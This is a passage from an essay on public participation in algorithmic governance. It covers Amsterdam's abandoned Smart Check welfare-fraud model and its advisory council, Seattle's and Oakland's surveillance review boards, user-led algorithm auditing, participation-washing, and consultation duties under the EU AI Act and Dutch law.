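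The city could have corrected the excess of investigations by raising the cut-off score, which would have flagged fewer people. More than half of the cases in the training data had warranted investigation, a far higher share than among ordinary applicants, and Lighthouse Reports concludes that the city had set the cut-off too low.

The new bias is harder to explain, and some of it may have been chance. Suppose half of the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 8 percent of the men. A rate 22 percent higher for women would mean about 14 extra women were wrongly flagged, and chance would produce a gap that large about one time in five. If the model made more errors than this, chance would be a less likely explanation. The model had also replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city couldn't compare the two on the same applications.

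De Koning and some colleagues wanted about 12 more months to improve the model, but in late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said that he would have found it very hard to justify a pilot whose algorithm "contained enormous bias", and that some parties would rightly have criticised him. The city estimated that it had spent €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

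Amsterdam then went back to relying on caseworkers, whom its own analysis had found to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, called this "a bit like no decision". Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, agreed that the existing process discriminated and added that the group had always said so. The city promised a report on its caseworkers' biases but has postponed it several times.

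### How far the objections mattered

The city dropped variables after hearing from the Participation Council, so the council clearly influenced the design, but it did not influence the decision to go ahead. The city continued for 20 months after the letter asking it to stop, and when it did stop, officials cited the pilot's results as the reason. They would probably have stopped after those results even if nobody had consulted benefit recipients.

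The objections may still have made stopping easier. Groot Wassink expected criticism if he continued, and critics could have pointed out that the Participation Council, which represents recipients, had warned him. But he didn't mention the Council when he explained his decision, and the childcare scandal alone would have made any politician cautious. The evidence shows that the Council was right to worry about discrimination, but it doesn't show that the city listened.

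The changes the Participation Council won also had a limited effect. The first model was biased against migrants even though it used neither nationality nor age, so removing variables had not solved the problem. A power to demand a test before the city used the model on real applicants would have added little, because the city ran one voluntarily. A power to block the live pilot could have been useful, because the pilot put real applicants at risk of needless investigation, but the pilot also produced the evidence that ended the project.

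Amsterdam abolished the Participation Council two months after stopping the pilot. City of Amsterdam's *Besluit van de raad van de gemeente Amsterdam tot intrekking* (2024), the decision of 24 January, refers to an evaluation that found the arrangement was not working properly. It doesn't mention Smart Check, and the timing alone is not evidence of retaliation. But the abolition shows that an advisory body has little protection if the government it advises can dissolve it.

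### Seattle's and Oakland's surveillance boards

Under a 2017 ordinance, Seattle's city council reviews the surveillance technologies that city departments use. For each one, the Community Surveillance Working Group assesses the likely effect on civil liberties and marginalised communities, according to the City of Seattle's *Surveillance Advisory Working Group*. According to the city's *Surveillance Working Group Announcement*, at least five of the group's seven members must represent "equity-focused organizations" that serve groups historically subject to disproportionate surveillance, including communities of colour, immigrants and religious minorities.

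The working group can only advise. Under the municipal code, the chief technology officer may respond to its assessment but doesn't have to, and if the group takes longer than eight weeks, the council can proceed without the assessment.

The council has rejected the working group's advice on important questions. In February 2023 it unanimously approved six technologies that the police already used. *Seattle Has Ignored Concerns Over SPD Use of Surveillance Technologies* (Oron, 2023) reports that community members said the council had failed to incorporate the group's recommendations. In October 2024 the council approved street cameras and a "real-time crime center", where police watch live video and combine it with other data. The Urbanist reports that most of the working group had opposed any pilot of the technology and that the city's Office for Civil Rights had also objected.

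In September 2025 the council voted 7 to 2 to extend the cameras to three more areas and connect the city's traffic cameras to the centre (FOX 13 Seattle, *Seattle City Council approves expansion of crime cameras*). Another advisory body, the Community Police Commission, had written in a letter that community members were "overwhelmingly against expansion" (quoted in The Urbanist). Critics did get one safeguard, an amendment that allows a 60-day pause if there is evidence that immigration authorities could get the data for civil enforcement (West Seattle Blog, *City Council votes to expand surveillance-camera network for SPD’s Real-Time Crime Center*, 2025).

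The council voted to have the cameras, although the working group opposed having them at all. The group's reports may still have led to smaller changes in the rules, and these votes don't prove that the council was wrong.

Reserved seats also need people willing to fill them. The City of Seattle's *Community Surveillance Working Group Meeting Agenda & Minutes* (2023) records that recruitment had begun in April and had attracted only two applicants by the July meeting. The minutes give no reason, but some people may not have known about the group, and others may have doubted that joining was worth their time.

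Oakland, California, gives its Privacy Advisory Commission a limited power to delay new surveillance technology. Under chapter 9.64 of the city's municipal code, a department that wants it must take its proposal to the commission before the city council. The commission can recommend approval, changes or rejection. If it makes no recommendation within 90 days, the department can go to the council anyway, and the council decides. The rules for choosing the nine commissioners emphasize professional knowledge, in fields such as law, policing and computer security, more than membership of a heavily surveilled group.

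### What a delay achieved in Seattle

Seattle's mayor, Katie Wilson, had the power to impose a longer delay, and did so soon after taking office in 2026. She paused the new cameras while the Policing Project at New York University audited the crime centre. In October, two other reports found that the centre was showing traffic camera video without authorisation and that federal agencies had access to traffic camera data, according to Sundberg's *Recent SPD Surveillance Audits Highlight Overreach, Vulnerabilities* (2026).

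The Policing Project published its audit on 9 November. Barnett reports in *This Week on PubliCola* that the organisation made 19 recommendations and took no position on expansion. It called the evidence that such surveillance helps police solve or prevent crime "thin". Police had credited the centre with assisting in 17 homicide cases in 2025, but they counted any case in which an analyst took any action, such as checking one camera, whether or not the action helped.

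The next day Wilson announced that the expansion would go ahead. She accepted many of the recommendations, but not the most ambitious one, which would require police to get a warrant before searching old footage to trace a person's movements. She said police don't use the centre that way. The department confirmed this, but it has no policy forbidding the practice. Wilson also acknowledged that some risk would remain even if the city adopted every recommendation. Sundberg (2026) reports in *Wilson Greenlights Expansion of Surveillance in Seattle* that civil rights groups called her decision a betrayal of her campaign promises.

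The delay therefore produced useful evidence and some promises but did not change the main decision. The promises may be unreliable, because two of them, a public dashboard on how police use the centre and a single policy covering all surveillance, repeat commitments that the police made in 2024 and 2025 and did not complete. A public list of every accepted recommendation, with a deadline and a named official for each, would make missed commitments easier to notice. Automatically suspending the cameras after a missed deadline would give the police a stronger reason to meet it.

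The delay also ended before the city's Office of Inspector General and the University of Pennsylvania had finished studying whether the system reduces crime. They expect to report in early 2027, and Councilmember Eddie Lin said the city should have waited for them. By 14 November the council was considering legislation to restrict the expansion, according to KIRO 7's *Seattle residents express concerns over CCTV rollout* (2026).

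### What companies do with users' findings

Companies seldom give users even a formal advisory role, so what happens to a finding depends largely on the employees who receive it. For *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2023), Deng, Shen and colleagues interviewed 12 practitioners at nine technology companies. All 12 had involved users in looking for harmful behaviour in their companies' AI products. Most had run individual sessions or focus groups, and nine of them had also used crowdsourcing or collected feedback inside the product.

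The practitioners turned to users partly because their own tests missed things. One worked on a system whose images from around the world included signs in many languages that the team couldn't interpret. Another had tried using invented characters to represent Black artists, and realised that White employees were only imagining what such artists would think.

Five practitioners also used users' reports to persuade colleagues. One researcher said that engineers were confident in their model and rarely spoke to researchers, but became available once there were users' accounts to discuss. Another practitioner found that bad experiences persuaded business owners "way better than numbers". This gives lay auditors influence that a statistical audit may lack, but it also means that a vivid complaint can get more attention than a common fault. Practitioners who reviewed WeAudit's reports similarly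 said they would prioritise surprising ones.

The clearest example of a finding that changed a product comes from a team building a model to predict who would donate to an institution. The team's records were mostly of rich White donors. While the model was still in development, the team talked to donors from minority backgrounds, who challenged the model's objective. The team then reconsidered what the model should predict and how to develop it.

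Other findings met resistance inside the companies. Practitioners described worries about bad publicity, legal and privacy concerns, and profit motives that worked against protecting marginalised groups. Fairness wasn't part of the official job for three of the 12 practitioners, so a user's report might have been ignored if those three had changed jobs.

The interviews can't show how often companies act on users' findings. Deng and colleagues recruited people who already believed in involving users, and some of those who declined may have described their companies' practices less favorably. The researchers also had no access to company records. A company could provide better evidence by publishing how many reports it received, how many it confirmed, how many led to a change and how long each change took.

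### The charge of participation-washing

Some critics think consulting people without giving them power is worse than not consulting them. *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) applies the term "participation-washing" to efforts that organisers wrongly describe as participation, carry out badly, or use to present participants as supporting aims the organisers had already settled. The paper traces the problem back to well before AI, citing British colonial governments in Africa that ruled through local chiefs and presented this as participation in government.

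In the 1970s and 1980s large American companies involved office workers in designing the technology they would use, mainly to save time and money. Products improved, but the workers didn't necessarily benefit. AI developers have gone further in using people's labour without giving them influence. More than 49,000 online workers helped to check the 14 million pictures in ImageNet, a collection that researchers use to train and test image recognition. These workers participated in a sense, but the work gave none of them a say in how anyone used the results.

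Mona Sloane and colleagues made a similar point in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), which helped popularise the term. They distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice, and argue that developers should recognise and pay for the work instead of presenting it as empowerment.

Amsterdam's consultation changed the model, so it was not just for show, but the city's later description of it is closer to participation-washing. The City of Amsterdam's *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI* presents Smart Check as an example of working with citizens and says that the Participation Council "provided valuable input" on the algorithm's design and use. It mentions that the city eventually discontinued the algorithm, but not that the Participation Council had asked it to do so. Officials who read the guidelines for advice would therefore not learn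 that a panel can reject an algorithm as well as improve it.

### The case for refusing to take part

If an institution can use people's participation to make a system look legitimate, those people have a reason to refuse to take part. The case for refusal is strongest when they object to the system's purpose and the institution will discuss only its details. The Participation Council was in roughly this position. Its members thought the city shouldn't profile applicants, and every further meeting about variables would have been based on the assumption that it should. Refusing also leaves people more time for other work, such as campaigning or helping individual claimants.

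One reply is that people who leave lose their influence over the details, which can matter a great deal to those affected. The Participation Council withdrew before the city found the first model's bias and decided how to correct it. The city said it had not considered whether applicants had children, and Lighthouse Reports later found that the model was more likely to wrongly flag those who did. Van der Vliet had helped found a group for women on welfare in the 1970s. If the council had stayed, it might have asked about parents, though nobody can know whether the city would have changed anything.

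An institution can also keep its legitimacy when a group refuses to take part. Amsterdam carried on without the Participation Council and still cited its contribution. A refusal has more force when the institution needs something that only the group can supply, such as data, access to a community or legal consent. The Brooklyn tenants who defeated their landlord's facial recognition plan put more pressure on him than they would have by staying away from a meeting.

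Another objection is that a committee may not have the right to refuse a system on behalf of the people it represents. Fifteen committee members can decide not to give their own time, but some of the 35,000 people they represented might have preferred a good algorithm to biased caseworkers. The same doubt applies equally when a committee approves a system. In either case, the members should say how they consulted others and how many disagreed.

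A group can avoid some of these difficulties by setting conditions before it joins. It could ask the institution to state in writing whether the project could be cancelled, to answer each recommendation by a set date, and to publish the group's objections beside any statement that the group was consulted. If the institution refuses, the group learns early that its advice is unlikely to matter. An institution that agrees and then breaks its word gives the group a clear reason to leave, which it can state publicly.

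### Legal duties to consult

The law could reduce the need for such bargaining, but most of the best-known rules on AI only encourage institutions to consult affected people.

| Rule | What it says about affected people | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 27 | Certain deployers must identify the "groups likely to be affected" and the risks to them | Yes, but it contains no duty to consult |
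| EU AI Act, recital 96 | "Where appropriate", deployers "could involve relevant stakeholders" | No |
| Council of Europe, HUDERIA | Includes a process for engaging stakeholders | No |
| US NIST, AI Risk Management Framework | Consult affected communities "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance" | No |
| Dutch Participation Act, Article 47 | Municipalities must let benefit recipients advise early on policy | Yes |

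Article 27 of the AI Act applies mainly to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Before using a high-risk system, these organisations must assess its impact on fundamental rights. The assessment must describe the people affected, the specific risks to them, how people will oversee the system, and what the organisation will do if the risks occur, including how people can complain. The organisation must then notify a public authority of the results, but it does not have to speak to any of the people affected.

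Under Recital 96, deployers "could" involve representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations "where appropriate", particularly when a public body uses the system. This wording leaves the decision to the deployer, and a recital explains the purpose of a law but doesn't create duties by itself. Ragnedda and Ruiu suggest that the EU's official template for the assessment could make participation mandatory for consequential public uses. This would quickly strengthen the rule, though a template may not be able to impose a duty that the article leaves out. The EU has postponed the high-risk rules, so there is some time to settle the question.

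HUDERIA is the Council of Europe's method for assessing how an AI system could affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The assessment includes engaging stakeholders, analysing the context, judging the risks and planning how to reduce them. Governments can use HUDERIA to carry out the Council's AI convention, but they don't have to. The convention does bind the states that ratify it. Under Article 16, their risk measures must take into account the views of people whose rights may be affected, but here too only "where appropriate".

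Organisations that follow the voluntary US framework are expected to collect feedback from outside the development team and to decide whether a system should go ahead at all. That decision goes beyond what the AI Act's recital calls for. But "organizational risk tolerance" means the institution's tolerance, and an affected person may be much less willing to accept the same risk.

The Dutch duty is older than most AI rules and covers welfare policy in general. The City of Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025), the bylaw that set up the Participation Council's successor, explains what the national law requires. Every municipality must adopt rules that let recipients or their representatives give advice early, whether or not they are asked. The rules must also give them information and support, and let them add subjects to the agenda of regular meetings.

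The city executive appoints the six to twelve members of Amsterdam's new advisory board for three-year terms, renewable once. The executive must "expressly" weigh the board's advice if it arrives on time, normally within six weeks of a request. The bylaw doesn't require the executive to publish its reasons for rejecting advice. City staff draft the advice according to the board's wishes, which saves members work but lets the institution under review influence the wording.

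The bylaw bars former members of the Participation Council from joining the board. The city says this is to give other people a turn, but the rule also excludes those who know most about how Smart Check went. In October 2025, the City of Amsterdam's *Verordening van de raad van de gemeente Amsterdam tot wijziging* (2025) opened the board to people who the executive judges have relevant experience, expertise or ties to recipients. It sets a target of at least six members who are recipients or represent recipients' organisations.

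Even this binding duty only requires a city to listen. The duty already applied in March 2022, when the Participation Council asked Amsterdam to abandon Smart Check. The city still went on to test it.
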